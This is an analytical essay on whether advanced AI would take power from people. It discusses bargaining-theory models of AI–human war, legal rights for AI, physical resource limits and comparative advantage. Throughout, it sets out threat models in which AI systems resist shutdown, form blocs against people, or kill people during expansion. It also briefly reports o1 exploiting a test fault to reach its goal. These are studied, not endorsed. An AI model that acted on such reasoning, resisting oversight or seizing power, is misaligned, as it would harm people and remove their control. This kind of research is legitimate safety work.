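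Their experiments used a cooking game in which both cooks earn the same reward. The cooks can make nine soups if one of them uses a convenient shared pot, but then the other can ruin a soup by adding the wrong ingredient. They can make eight if each uses a private pot further away. With a *λ* of 0.25, the better of the two training methods reduced each cook's power over the other by about 60% and the task reward by about 10%. In a version where a wrong ingredient caused an explosion, the same method almost eliminated the danger, with a similar loss of reward.

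Li and Dennis present this as protection against accidents and sabotage, but it is also relevant to the claim by Ngo and colleagues that AI systems would have reason to take power from people who could disable them. The cooks protect themselves by depending less on each other, and neither loses the ability to cook. An AI system worried about people might similarly build its own power supply instead of attacking them. People would then keep their means but lose some of their power over the system, perhaps including the ability to switch it off. The experiments didn't test whether agents with conflicting goals would choose independence over attack, since the cooks wanted the same thing.

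A more direct approach is to give an AI system the goal of increasing people's power. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes a measure based on how well each person could achieve a wide range of possible goals. Such a system would still have to decide whose power to increase when one person's gain is another's loss. Yang and colleagues trained their assistant to maximise the user's and the bystander's empowerment together, with equal weight. In the 106 layouts where the ordinary assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of cases and had no significant effect in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals, and the researchers found no objective basis for deciding how much weight each person should get.

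## Models of when force pays better than trade

The agents in these simulations could not make deals. Political scientists who study war usually assume that the two sides can bargain, and ask why they would fight instead.

### Why war needs a further cause

The political scientist James Fearon set out the standard model in 1995. Two sides want the same resources. They can agree on a split or fight, in which case the winner takes whatever the war hasn't destroyed. Suppose side A would win with probability *p*, and war would destroy a fraction *d* of the resources. On average, A would get *p*(1 − *d*) by fighting and B would get (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). These add up to 1 − *d*, which is less than the whole, so some split gives both sides more than they expect from war. According to Game Theory 101's *The Algebraic Bargaining Model of War*, this is true whatever the odds and however much war destroys,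 as long as it destroys something.

Suppose an AI and humanity could either fight over 100 units or agree to split them. If the AI would win with probability 0.7 and war would destroy 20 units, fighting is worth 0.7 × 80 = 56 units to the AI and 0.3 × 80 = 24 to people. Both sides would do better with any split that gives the AI between 56 and 76 units than they would by fighting.

Now suppose the AI would win with probability 0.99 and war would destroy only 1 unit. Fighting is worth 98.01 to the AI and 0.99 to people, so both sides prefer to war any split that gives the AI between 98.01 and 99.01. Any such split leaves people with less than 2 units. If they started with nearly everything, they would lose almost all of it even without a war.

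Barnett is therefore right that the waste of war gives even a very strong AI a reason to settle. But the waste affects only the width of the range of deals that both sides would prefer to war. That width always equals the amount that war would destroy. Where the range lies depends mostly on who would win, so peace can hold while the human share collapses as an AI grows stronger. A small share might still be worth a lot if the total were growing, but the total in this model is fixed.

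These settlements also differ from ordinary trade, such as the baker selling a loaf. In Fearon's model nobody produces anything, and the weaker side gives up resources because the stronger side could otherwise take them. An AI could gain power this way without violence, but people would still lose what it gained.

### How bargaining could fail

If a deal better than war always exists, something else must explain why wars happen. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) that the usual causes of war would be especially strong between people and AI systems that have roughly human-level ability and goals that conflict with ours.

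Bargaining can fail because the two sides disagree about who would win a war. Suppose they are dividing 100 units and war would destroy 20 of them. The AI puts its chance of winning at 0.9, and people put it at 0.4. The AI expects to get 72 units by fighting, so it will accept nothing less. People expect to get 48 by fighting, so they will offer at most 52, and no deal is possible. When war would destroy 20 units, bargaining breaks down if the AI's estimate of its chances is more than 25 percentage points higher than people's estimate. If war would destroy only 1 unit, a gap of just over one percentage point is enough.

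Goldstein expects people and AI systems to differ widely in their estimates of who would win a war. Scores on benchmark tests don't translate into odds of winning, no such war has been fought before, and researchers understand little about how AI systems reach their decisions. Weapons that kill people may do nothing to software. Goldstein acknowledges that both sides might find the outcome equally hard to predict and still agree on the odds, but they may analyse evidence in very different ways, and each has a reason to bluff. People may also be overconfident and see no need to bargain with AI because they assume it will always be docile.

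Even two sides that agree on the odds may not trust each other to keep a deal, especially if one of them is getting stronger. For example, an AI and its opponent might bargain in two rounds, each over 100 units. A war in either round would destroy 20 units, and the winner of a war in the first round would also take everything in the second. The AI would win a war in the first round with probability 0.2 and a war in the second with probability 0.9.

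Fighting now is worth 0.8 × 180 = 144 units to people and 36 to the AI. Both would do better with a peaceful deal that gave people 150 of the 200 units and the AI 50. But even if people kept all 100 units in the first round, the AI would have to leave them another 50 in the second, and by then it could get 72 by fighting. People can't believe its promise to accept only 50, so they do better to attack while they are still likely to win.

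Goldstein expects AI systems to gain power quickly and perhaps in sudden jumps, because they improve with more data and computing power and may eventually improve themselves. Fearon later argued that gradual shifts in power leave more room for bargaining than sudden ones. In the example, a deal would be possible if the AI's chance of winning in the second round stayed below 0.7. This supports Goldstein's proposal to limit how fast AI capabilities grow.

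Some deals would change who is stronger. An AI that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker in every later negotiation, and people who let an AI improve itself become weaker relative to it. Goldstein thinks compromise is unusually difficult in such cases. Ngo and colleagues expect AI systems to take power from people partly because people could disable them, and people's ability to do so may be one of the hardest things to bargain over.

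Goldstein's remaining cause concerns how far a war would go once it started. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both keep the war limited and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. So a side benefits from holding back only if it expects the other to do the same. Human enemies often limit a war by settling on an obvious boundary, such as a river or a ban on poison gas. These limits work partly because both sides have something similar to protect. An AI might have no civilians or cities, and its data centres might be inside our cities. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems a territory, such as Antarctica, so that a war could centre on its borders.

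Goldstein doesn't estimate how likely war is. Better measurement of what AI systems can do might reduce several of these problems, but solving them would only bring the two sides back to Fearon's range of peaceful splits and wouldn't improve the human share.

### Giving AI systems something to lose

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes making peace more valuable to both sides. It begins with current law, under which AI systems are property. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals has a strong incentive to replace it with one that shares 80%, and the first AI has a strong incentive to resist. Each side can either try to disempower the other permanently ("attack") or pursue its own goals and leave the other alone ("ignore"). In this table and the next two, the AI's payoff comes first.

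| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI ignores people | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Attacking gives each side a higher payoff, whatever the other side does. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, when they would have got 3,000 each if neither attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening to punish the AI wouldn't deter it, because it already expects people to shut it down.

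Salib and Goldstein represent a right not to be deleted as a transfer of 1,500 from people to an AI that obeys them. People can still exploit the AI's work, but they can't treat it as badly as before.

| | People exploit the AI | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI obeys | 1,500, 3,500 | 3,000, 3,000 |

The stable outcome is now for people to exploit the AI and for the AI to obey, but this depends on the exact payoffs. The AI prefers obeying only if it gets more than 1,000, and people prefer exploiting it only if they keep more than 3,000. If there were only 3,999 to divide instead of 5,000, no transfer could satisfy both conditions. The AI would also have reason to doubt that people would respect a right that required them to give up so much.

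Salib and Goldstein instead want the law to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can. A contract not to go to war would be useless, because the courts might not survive the war to enforce it. But courts could enforce ordinary contracts, such as one to trade computing power for a new vaccine. In the model, each completed trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking.

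| | People attack | People trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI trades | 0, 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Critics argue that an AI doesn't need to care about people at all to prefer trade to war, because trade creates value and war destroys it.

However, mutual attack is still a stable outcome, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge, because a side that expects an attack does better to attack too. The more trade is worth, the less trust peace requires. If trade is worth 10,000 to each side, the AI should choose it if it thinks there is more than a one in six chance that people will too. If trade is worth only 5,001, the AI has to be 99.9% sure. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would also help here, by signalling that people intend to trade.

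The count of 1,667 trades also depends on valuing distant gains as much as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting future gains would generally just mean more trades were needed, but this is true only if the discount is tiny. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance after each trade that no more will follow. The two sides can then expect about 1,000 trades, worth 3,000 to each, so attacking is the better choice. For trade to be worth more than 5,000, that chance has to be below six in ten thousand.

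A more serious problem is that the reward for attacking stays at 5,000 while the gains from trade keep growing. An AI that defeated people could keep producing things with everything it had seized. Trade is better for it only if people's future contributions are worth more than what it could do with the resources they use, and we can't tell from the table whether they are.

Salib and Goldstein accept part of this objection. They write that if people had nothing useful to offer, an AI's best strategy would again be to seize people's resources. Trade in resources alone would keep the peace only until the AI had bought the ones it wanted. They think human work could stay valuable even to an AI that was better at every task, provided that people didn't use up the resource the AI was shortest of, such as energy. Peace also requires that neither side know when trade will end. If both sides knew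 that human work would be worthless in ten years, the AI would have reason to attack then, and people would have reason to attack sooner.

Salib and Goldstein defend letting a misaligned AI get rich on the grounds that the risk depends on whether conquest is worth more to the AI than continued trade, not on whether conquest would succeed. But the chance of success affects what conquest is worth to the AI, so a richer AI will be more tempted unless trade also becomes more valuable. As safeguards, they would deny AI systems the right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private, and AI systems could lose their other rights if they used their wealth to become more dangerous. Courts could also fine them, which is possible only if they own something.

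### The peaceful option, the odds and restraint

In these models, the AI cares only about what it ends up with. Carlsmith's condition for attempting a takeover, *p*(*G* − *C*) + (1 − *p*)*F* > *S*, also includes *C*, how bad the AI considers what it would have to do along the way. The peaceful option, *S*, can be whatever people offer in a settlement, so the condition can be combined with Fearon's model.

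When the AI would win with probability 0.7 and war would destroy 20 units, *G* is 80. If the AI doesn't mind violence and gets nothing from a failed attempt, it will accept any settlement above 56. If violence is as bad for it as losing 30 units, it will accept anything above 0.7 × 50 = 35. If instead it doesn't mind violence but failing is as bad for it as losing 50 units, perhaps because people would delete it, its minimum falls from 56 to 41.

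If a much stronger AI would win with probability 0.99 and war would destroy 1 unit, the same fear of failure lowers the minimum it would accept from 98.01 by only half a unit, while the same dislike of violence lowers it to about 68. As AI systems grow stronger, people's share may therefore depend more on what the systems are unwilling to do than on what they fear. This assumes that a strong AI can't find a way to take over without doing anything it dislikes, an assumption Carlsmith doubts.

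People could also make war more destructive. Salib and Goldstein mention a possible system that would automatically destroy valuable resources if an AI took over. Suppose this raised the amount that war would destroy from 1 unit to 50. The AI would then accept as little as 49.5, but people would accept as little as 0.5, since war would be worse for them too. The model doesn't predict where in this wide range they would settle, so the threat could get people a much better deal but wouldn't guarantee one.

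Some AI systems would never compare force with trade. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* lists several conditions that an AI must meet first. The AI must consider plans for taking over, stick to the plan it chooses, and care about results far enough in the future for a takeover to be worthwhile. Carlsmith thinks the usual argument that AI systems will care about the distant future is a weak point in the case for AI risk.

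The value of winning also depends on what a takeover would leave behind. Carlsmith gives the analogy of a flourishing kingdom that someone would gladly accept as a gift but could conquer only by turning it into a nuclear wasteland.

### The middle range of capability

Bales's argument that AI systems would seek control over people applies only to a middle range of capability, which he calls the Goldilocks zone. Systems in this range can overpower people but could still benefit from human work or be harmed by human resistance.

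If AI capabilities grow fairly continuously, systems should at some point pass through the range where they can overpower people but still need them. Bales notes that this range might not exist, because any system able to overpower people might also be able to do without them. But a system with uneven abilities, such as one that is very good at hacking but needs people to repair its hardware, might stay in the range for a long time. Even then, stronger AI systems might decide what happened to people, or the system might use other AIs' labour instead of people's.

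Salib and Goldstein also limit their argument to AI systems of moderate power, but they reach a more hopeful conclusion. When people's work is useful and their resistance is dangerous, an AI has a reason to control them, but it also has a reason to trade with them, since trade would get it their work and give them less reason to resist. We therefore can't tell just from an AI's moderate power whether it will control people or trade with them.

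Bales thinks it far from inevitable that force would serve an AI better than trade. Countries often trade for the products of each other's work because war is expensive even for the winner and nobody can be sure of winning. People attacked by an AI would probably fight back with the AI systems they still controlled, and even weaker systems might reduce the attacker's advantage. But Bales also thinks there are plausible cases in which force is still the most effective way for one group to get useful work from another.

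Trade wouldn't necessarily protect people from domination. Bales notes that critics see the US-backed Bretton Woods institutions and China's Belt and Road Initiative as ways of wielding power over other countries. AI systems might similarly use economic pressure and social manipulation to control people without force. Bales adds that this claim would need a separate argument about how economic relationships lead to disempowerment.

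Above the middle range, an AI would have little reason to rule people. If its goals were modest, it might leave them alone, and any earlier disempowerment might be temporary. But it would have lost one of its reasons not to harm them, and it might change the world drastically for its own purposes.

In Fearon's model, the AI's chance of winning would be close to 1, and war would destroy almost nothing it valued. A peaceful split would still exist, but it would save the AI so little that negotiating might use up more than it saved. Goldstein leaves such cases out of his analysis, comparing them to people stepping on anthills. Benson-Tilsen and Soares predict that a maximiser will use force as soon as it yields slightly more than trade. This prediction is most worrying here, where force might have that small advantage.

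### Several AIs and mixed alliances

The models so far have only two players. Salib and Goldstein defend this simplification by suggesting that copies of one AI with identical goals might act as a single player, and that the first highly capable AI might discourage investment in others. But there may be several AIs with different goals, none strong enough to defeat everyone else. People could then side with some AIs against others, as both Barnett and Bales suggest.

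A conflict between AIs could give people more influence than their own strength would. Suppose two evenly matched AIs are likely to fight over 100 units, and war would destroy 20 of them. People have no chance of winning alone, but they can raise either AI's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.6 by joining it. Each AI expects 48 units if people help it and 32 if they help its rival, so it would be willing to give them up to 16 units for their help.

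Carlsmith notes that takeover is less attractive to an AI that needs allies, because it has to share what it wins. Suppose five equally strong AIs could take over only if all of them took part, and that together they would win with probability 0.99 and destroy 1 unit. The group would expect 98.01 units, or about 19.6 for each AI. People could offer one of them 25 units to stay out. The others might try to match this offer, but every member is equally necessary and could also demand 25 units, and five such payments would total more than the group expects to win.

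The plan works only if the AI believes people will pay, and if the five haven't already made binding agreements with one another. According to *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, advanced AIs might be able to make credible commitments that humans can't, and could use them when bargaining with each other. Two AIs might agree to simulate a war and accept the result, which would settle their dispute without the waste of fighting a real one. The AIs could then face people as a single bloc, with all the advantages of the strong AI in Fearon's model.

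Goldstein describes how such a bloc might form. AI systems could first go on strike against the companies that use their labour, then pool money for research, and later set up police forces and taxes. To make this less likely, he suggests building AI systems that think very differently from one another, and giving them political and legal rights in existing countries so that they identify with those countries instead of with each other. Similarly, Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AI systems a right to copy themselves, because an AI that could easily coordinate with many copies of itself might no longer gain more from trade than from force.

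If there were several AIs, each might also have less incentive to trade with people. Bales cites research suggesting that countries with many trading partners depend less on peace with any one of them. An AI that could buy what it needed from other AIs would lose less by attacking people.

Alliances with AIs may also be temporary. In the example with two evenly matched rivals, people can demand up to 16 units for their help only while both AIs are still competing. Once their ally has won, people can bargain only with it, and it has little reason to keep giving them units unless they can still offer something it wants or it is unwilling to break its promise.

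## How much matter and energy there is to compete for

An AI that no longer needed allies or trading partners might still leave people alone if it already had more than it could use. Defenders of the last step answer that matter and energy are finite. How soon an AI would want the resources people depend on depends on the total supply and how fast the AI's demand grows.

### Present use and physical limits

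The Sun gives off about 3.86 × 10²⁶ watts. Kennewell and McDonald calculate in *The Solar Constant*, a fact sheet from an Australian government agency, that Earth intercepts about 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts of this, or less than half a billionth. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) puts the world's energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules, which is an average of about 1.9 × 10¹³ watts. Earth therefore receives about 9,200 times as much power as people use, and the Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much.

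Exponential growth would use up even these margins fairly quickly. If demand starts at *P*₀ and grows by a fraction *a* each year, the number of years it takes to reach *P* is

*t* = ln(*P*/*P*₀) / ln(1 + *a*)

If energy demand grew by 3% a year, it would equal all the sunlight reaching Earth after about 309 years and the Sun's whole output after about 1,037. In 2025, total energy supply grew by 1.7% and solar power by about 30%. The table gives rounded times for three growth rates, and its first two rows show limits set by heat.

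| Limit | Power in watts | Years at 1.7% | Years at 3% | Years at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat warms Earth by 6°C | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ | 370 | 210 | 24 |
| Waste heat warms Earth by 42°C | 8.8 × 10¹⁶ | 500 | 290 | 32 |
| All the sunlight Earth intercepts | 1.75 × 10¹⁷ | 540 | 310 | 35 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.86 × 10²⁶ | 1,820 | 1,040 | 117 |

These calculations are not forecasts. The physicist Thomas Murphy makes a similar one in *Limits to economic growth* to show that past growth can't continue, and he thinks human energy use will more likely peak within decades. At the 2.3% growth rate he uses, people would need the output of every star in the galaxy about 1,100 years after they needed all of the Sun's. Light takes 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so they couldn't reach most of those stars in time. At 3% growth, doubling the supply would delay the limit by only 23 years.

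The last column may be the most relevant to AI, because AI systems that could build their own factories might expand much faster than human economies have. Defenders are therefore right that a finite supply would eventually constrain any agent whose demand kept growing at a steady rate. But people need only a tiny part of the total, so an AI could have almost all of it and still leave them what they need. Yudkowsky points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts, or about two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output, would keep everyone's body working. Growing food takes much more sunlight than the food contains, and people want more than food, but even all the energy they use now is only one part in 20 trillion of the Sun's output.

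### Heat as an earlier limit

People could run into trouble long before anyone ran short of energy. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, start from the fact that nearly all the energy a civilisation uses ends up as heat. In their model, a planet with a surface temperature of *T* warms by

Δ*T* = *T* × [(1 + *Q*/*S*)^¼ − 1]

where *Q* is the waste heat per square metre and *S* is the sunlight absorbed per square metre (averaged over the whole planet, about 238 watts for Earth). Waste heat currently comes to about 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 for the warming effect of greenhouse gases, so it hardly matters yet. At about 20 watts, Earth would warm by 6°C, which might be enough to make global biodiversity collapse. At about 172 watts, it would warm by 42°C and could lose much of its liquid water.

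Clean energy would only partly solve this problem. Nuclear fusion would release new heat, just as coal does. Solar panels on the ground would add less heat because the ground already absorbs most of the sunlight that reaches it, but panels that absorbed everything would still capture the roughly 30% that Earth now reflects. Solar energy collected in space and sent to Earth would all become additional heat.

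Kokotajlo's story of factories that boil the seas is therefore more plausible than it sounds. AI systems could make Earth uninhabitable without taking anything people owned, because people need a planet close to its present temperature and machines may not. Using only about 6% as much power as Earth receives from the Sun could produce enough heat to do this. If people could enforce a limit on heat, growing industries would have to move into space, where they would do much less harm. An AI indifferent to people would not have that reason to move, though its computers might be easier to cool there.

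### The argument from abundance

The mathematical physicist Frank Tipler (2015), in *AI's Will Save Us All*, expects AI systems to leave Earth voluntarily. He sees no reason for violence between them and people, because people are adapted to the planet's thin layer of oxygen, while AI systems will have the whole universe to expand into. He compares Earth to the East African Rift Valley, where humans originated before almost all of them left.

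The comparison doesn't quite support Tipler, because although most of humanity went elsewhere, people still live in the Rift Valley and use its land. He also suggests that AI systems might take apart the Moon or Mars, but he doesn't explain why systems willing to do that would leave Earth intact.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer Tipler with a model in which an AI uses Earth as well as the asteroids unless stripping Earth uses up more resources than it yields. They doubt that stripping Earth would result in a net loss, because each square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and the living things on it store about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy.

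That store can be used only once, and it holds about as much energy as ten days of sunlight. If every square metre of the planet held as much, the total would be about 5 × 10²² joules. This is roughly 85 years of human energy use at the present rate, but the Sun gives off as much in about a seventh of a millisecond. The biosphere would be a valuable fuel for an AI whose industry was about the size of ours, but almost worthless to one that already controlled the Sun's output. If an AI ever burned it for energy, it would probably do so early in its growth.

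Yudkowsky gives the best-known reply to the argument from abundance in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute republished from his Twitter posts. He imagines a superintelligence building a Dyson shell, a layer of solar collectors surrounding the Sun. Leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth would reduce the energy it collects by about 4.5 parts in ten billion. The same share of businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune would be about $77, yet you can't expect him to give you $77 just because he wouldn't miss it.

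The hole would have to follow Earth around its orbit. A fixed gap wide enough to give Earth sunlight all year would take up about 1/24,000 of the shell, nearly 100,000 times as much as a moving hole. The same share of Arnault's fortune would be about $7 million. Still, an AI able to build such a shell could presumably move its collectors out of the way.

Yudkowsky argues that people could pay for the sunlight only if they made better use of it than the AI could, by the AI's own standards. His more basic point is that a low price doesn't give anyone a reason to buy. He says that Arnault could easily spend $77 on a cookie "if he wanted to", and that whether he would depends almost entirely on that desire and very little on his wealth.

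This refutes Tipler's argument as it stands, but the amount of wealth still matters if the AI cares about people at all. Yudkowsky asks why anyone who could make an AI care about people would also need the Solar System to be large. One answer is that its size determines how much the AI has to care. If Earth's sunlight were half of the total, only an AI that cared about people as much as all its other goals combined would give it up. But it is less than a billionth of the total, so a very weak preference might be enough.

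### Goals that level off

How strongly an AI would compete for resources also depends on what it gains from having more. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) compares two kinds of AI, each with a 50% chance of taking over the universe if it tries. The first wants as many paperclips as possible, and its utility rises in proportion to its resources. Attempting a takeover is worth as much to it as owning half the universe, so people would have to offer it more than half to stop it from trying.

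The second AI gains less and less from each extra dollar. Its utility from having *w* dollars is

*u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−0.01*w*)

which never rises above 1, however rich it gets. A 50% chance of owning the universe is therefore worth no more than 0.5 to it. If it thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it $394, the promise is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−3.94)), which is also slightly more than 0.5. So it prefers the promise. Even if its gains levelled off 10,000 times more slowly, about $3.94 million would be enough.

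The two AIs exist in the same universe with the same resources, but the first is nearly impossible to buy off, while buying off the second would cost less than a cheap laptop. The first kind of AI might have reason to fight people over who controls the future, even with plenty for everyone. The second would have no reason to take a serious risk to get more than it could earn.

However, the second AI would still slightly prefer to have more than $1,000, even though that amount would already give it 99.995% of its maximum possible utility. If it could take Earth with no effort or risk, and cared about nothing else, it would do so. The deal also works only while the AI thinks people are more likely to pay than it is to win. Goals that level off could therefore do a lot to prevent a takeover attempt, but they don't guarantee that an AI certain of winning would spare anyone.

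Yudkowsky doubts that AI systems will be so easily satisfied. If OpenAI built an AI that went off into the woods with a small solar panel, the company would count it as a failure and build another. Developers want systems that work hard on difficult problems, and one system with unlimited wants would be enough to use up the sunlight. He gives the example of o1, an OpenAI model released in 2024. In a security test, o1 was supposed to break into a program and retrieve a secret text, but a fault in the test had kept the program from starting. The model found another fault, used it to start the program, and made it output the text.

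The model was persistent, but that doesn't mean its wants were unlimited. What it did after meeting an obstacle served its narrow task. Yudkowsky also argues that an AI with limited wants might build a successor without such limits, because that would be an easy way to satisfy its own wants. This could happen, though an AI that didn't want to lose what it had might see such a successor as a threat. *Risk-Averse AIs* is cautiously optimistic about training, partly because many degrees of risk aversion would be enough to make deals possible. It also suggests that diminishing gains help explain why people rarely try to take over the world.

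### Why Earth might come first

Even an AI with limited wants could be dangerous, because its first factories would be on Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine one that would be satisfied with a few solar systems. The most direct way to reach them might be to use up Earth's resources. The AI could get everything it wanted without killing anyone, but if it didn't care about people, it might not bother to find out how.

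*On Eating the Sun* notes that the next-nearest star is about 4.25 light-years away and that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within 4 light-years. An AI would therefore probably expand through the Solar System first. If it surrounded the Sun with collectors or took the Sun apart, Earth would freeze, even if the AI never touched the planet.

Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that energy from the biosphere could help an AI design or launch its space probes sooner. Distant galaxies are moving out of reach as the universe expands, so an earlier start would let it reach more of them. He adds that an AI might find it easier to kill people than to watch them forever in case they built a rival.

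This last motive depends on how hard people would be to watch, not on energy, so abundance wouldn't remove it. Another commenter on Soares's post argues that an advanced AI could assign several superintelligent police systems to every person using little energy compared with what people already use. A weaker AI, still unsure of its position, would have more reason to see people as a threat.

### The price of sparing people

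Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that Soares should estimate how much an AI would lose by sparing people. He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. He thought the main loss from sparing people would be the delay from keeping Earth habitable during rapid industrial growth, which would be closer to a month than a year. The energy available from the biosphere would be negligible by comparison, in his view.

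Losing a month would matter little to an AI that expected to use its resources for ten billion years, because a month is about one part in 120 billion of that time. Christiano concluded that even a very slight preference for or against human survival would outweigh anything the AI gained incidentally from Earth's resources. Humanity would spend more than a trillionth of its income (about $100 a year) on many things, including protecting the environment and respecting gods that most people don't believe in. He thought an AI might well care at least that much about the civilisation that made it.

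Soares answered that his post was about an AI that didn't care about people at all. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but expected it to replace humans with a version it liked better. Similarly, people who protect nature might redesign it to remove the suffering of wild animals, and it would no longer be the nature they started with. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another supplement to the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% nice, and that most ways of having slightly human-like preferences don't lead to a slightly nice future for humans.

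Soares and Christiano both expect people to die if an AI has all the power and is completely indifferent to them, and neither thinks that sparing them would take a large share of the AI's resources. They disagree about whether an AI is likely to care a little, and whether that care would be for actual people. Measurements of energy can't settle this disagreement, but they do show that an AI whose goal always gains from more resources could still let people live, provided that it also cared about them slightly.

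Christiano also mentioned reasons for an AI to spare people that don't depend on caring about them. For example, it might suspect that it was in a simulation run by someone who rewarded kindness. Soares thought it plausible that an AI would save records of human brains and sell them to aliens, but he was sceptical of the more elaborate arguments. These possibilities are hard to assess, but if sparing people took only a billionth of the AI's resources, even an unlikely reward might be reason enough to do it.

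### When a small delay becomes expensive

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* also estimates that if misaligned AI systems took over, keeping people alive would probably delay the systems' expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of their long-run resources. Redwood thinks it about 85% likely that the systems would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive. It still puts the chance that industrial growth kills a large fraction of humanity at about 25%, allowing for cases where a small motivation isn't enough.

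Impatience is one of those cases. An AI that valued everything 10% less for each year it had to wait would lose almost 1% of the total value from a month's delay, millions of times as much as a patient AI would lose. Redwood notes that such an AI would also gain less from a takeover that took years and might be more willing to accept a deal.

Competition between AI systems may be more dangerous. Suppose two of them start at the same size, each doubles its industry every month, and they will divide the resources of space in proportion to their size. If one pauses for a month to protect the oceans, its rival becomes twice as large, and its own share falls from a half to a third, even though the delay barely reduces the total. Both might prefer an agreement to protect Earth, but either would lose too much by doing it alone. Christiano thought conflict of this kind was the most likely reason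 for humanity to die after an AI takeover. Soares expected one AI to win too quickly for a long struggle over resources.

Matter and energy are equally abundant in both cases, but only one side can be ahead of its rival, however much energy is available. AI systems might also kill people directly during a takeover if they weren't strong enough to win safely otherwise. Taking all these causes together, Redwood expects about half of all people to die if misaligned AI systems take over, and puts the chance of extinction at about 25%. It describes these as rough guesses on a very speculative subject.

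Survival could also mean several things. According to Redwood, preserving Earth would take more resources than keeping people alive in shelters after the oceans had gone, which would take more than keeping them only as computer simulations of their brains. An AI only slightly motivated to keep people alive might choose one of the options that takes fewer resources. Even if it preserved Earth and people lived well there, it would still decide what happened everywhere else. People would then have avoided incapacitation in Bales's sense, but not disenfranchisement. The fact that human survival would take few resources is therefore a much better reason to doubt extinction than to doubt that people would lose power.

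### Who is buying resources now

Today's competition for resources is over power stations and grid connections. The Energy Institute lists data centres, AI and electric vehicles among the new sources of electricity demand that continued to grow in 2025. Total electricity demand rose by 3%. Energy supply from every source also rose, by about 10 exajoules in total. Renewables contributed the most to this increase, for the first time outside a recession.

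Over the past 75 years, the world's energy demand has grown sixfold and its economy 14-fold, so each unit of energy now supports more than twice as much output. Critics of the last step can fairly cite this record. When buyers have wanted more energy, producers have usually found more, and people have learned to do more with it. If producers have time to build more supply, one buyer can use more energy without leaving less for others.

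When AI uses more energy, people can lose out until supply grows. Suppose a town's grid can deliver 100 megawatts, existing customers use 90, and a new data centre wants 30. The grid would be 20 megawatts short, so until someone adds capacity, prices will have to rise or someone will have to go without. A new solar farm and power line could restore what everyone had before, but household bills might stay higher if the utility spread the cost of the line across all its customers. If the data centre paid for the new capacity itself, its neighbours might lose nothing.

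Such delays are common. In the Energy Institute's review, the consultancy Kearney, which collaborated on it, warns that grids and storage aren't growing as fast as renewable generation. New supply can also harm people who never deal with the buyer. When US gas prices rose by 50% in 2025, power companies switched to coal, and American coal consumption grew by 10%. Fossil fuels still provided 86% of the world's energy that year.

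It is harder to increase the supply of water and land than the supply of electricity. A data centre that cools its machines by evaporating water may compete with farms and households that depend on the same river or aquifer. Operators can choose wetter places or use cooling systems that need less water but may need more electricity. Land used for data centres and solar farms is also unavailable for most other purposes, and competition for it can raise rents even when nobody takes land by force. These conflicts are local and can be serious for a particular town even when the world as a whole has plenty of water and land.

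In all these cases, the buyers are companies run by people, and they build data centres because they expect customers to pay for AI. So these disputes show that demand for AI can leave some people with less, at least for a while, but they are not evidence that AI systems seek resources for themselves. A town that objects can appeal to regulators, courts and voters, who still have authority over the company. The income from a data centre goes to its owners, who may use it to outbid others for the next site.

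## Economic models of trade with more productive AI

Critics of the last step expect AI systems to get most of what they want by trading. Economists have a standard argument that such trade would benefit people even if AI were better than them at every kind of work. The argument is valid, but it doesn't show that people could live on what they earned.

### Comparative advantage

Suppose a person can make either 4 meals or 1 tool in a day, while an AI can make 20 meals or 20 tools. The AI is better at both, but it gives up one tool for each meal it makes, while the person gives up only a quarter of a tool. Because she gives up less to make a meal, she has a comparative advantage in meals.

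On her own, she might split her day equally between meals and tools and end up with 2 meals and half a tool. If she makes 4 meals instead and trades 2 of them to the AI for a tool, she has 2 meals and a whole tool. The AI gains too, because making those 2 meals itself would have meant making 2 fewer tools. Both benefit from any exchange rate between a quarter of a tool and one tool per meal.

However, the theorem compares trade with no trade, rather than life before and after the AI arrived. Suppose everyone was once like the person in the example, so that a tool sold for 4 meals. A toolmaker who can't switch to cooking used to earn 4 meals a day. Now that the AI sells tools for 2 meals each, the cooks are better off, but her income has halved to 2 meals a day.

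The theorem also does not guarantee that anyone will earn enough to live on. Barnett, who expects AI systems to prefer trade to war, makes this point in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025). Comparative advantage determines who should do which job, but wages can still be too low to buy food. A comment on *AGI will not make labor worthless* adds that about 20% of people in Africa are undernourished today, even though comparative advantage applies to them too.

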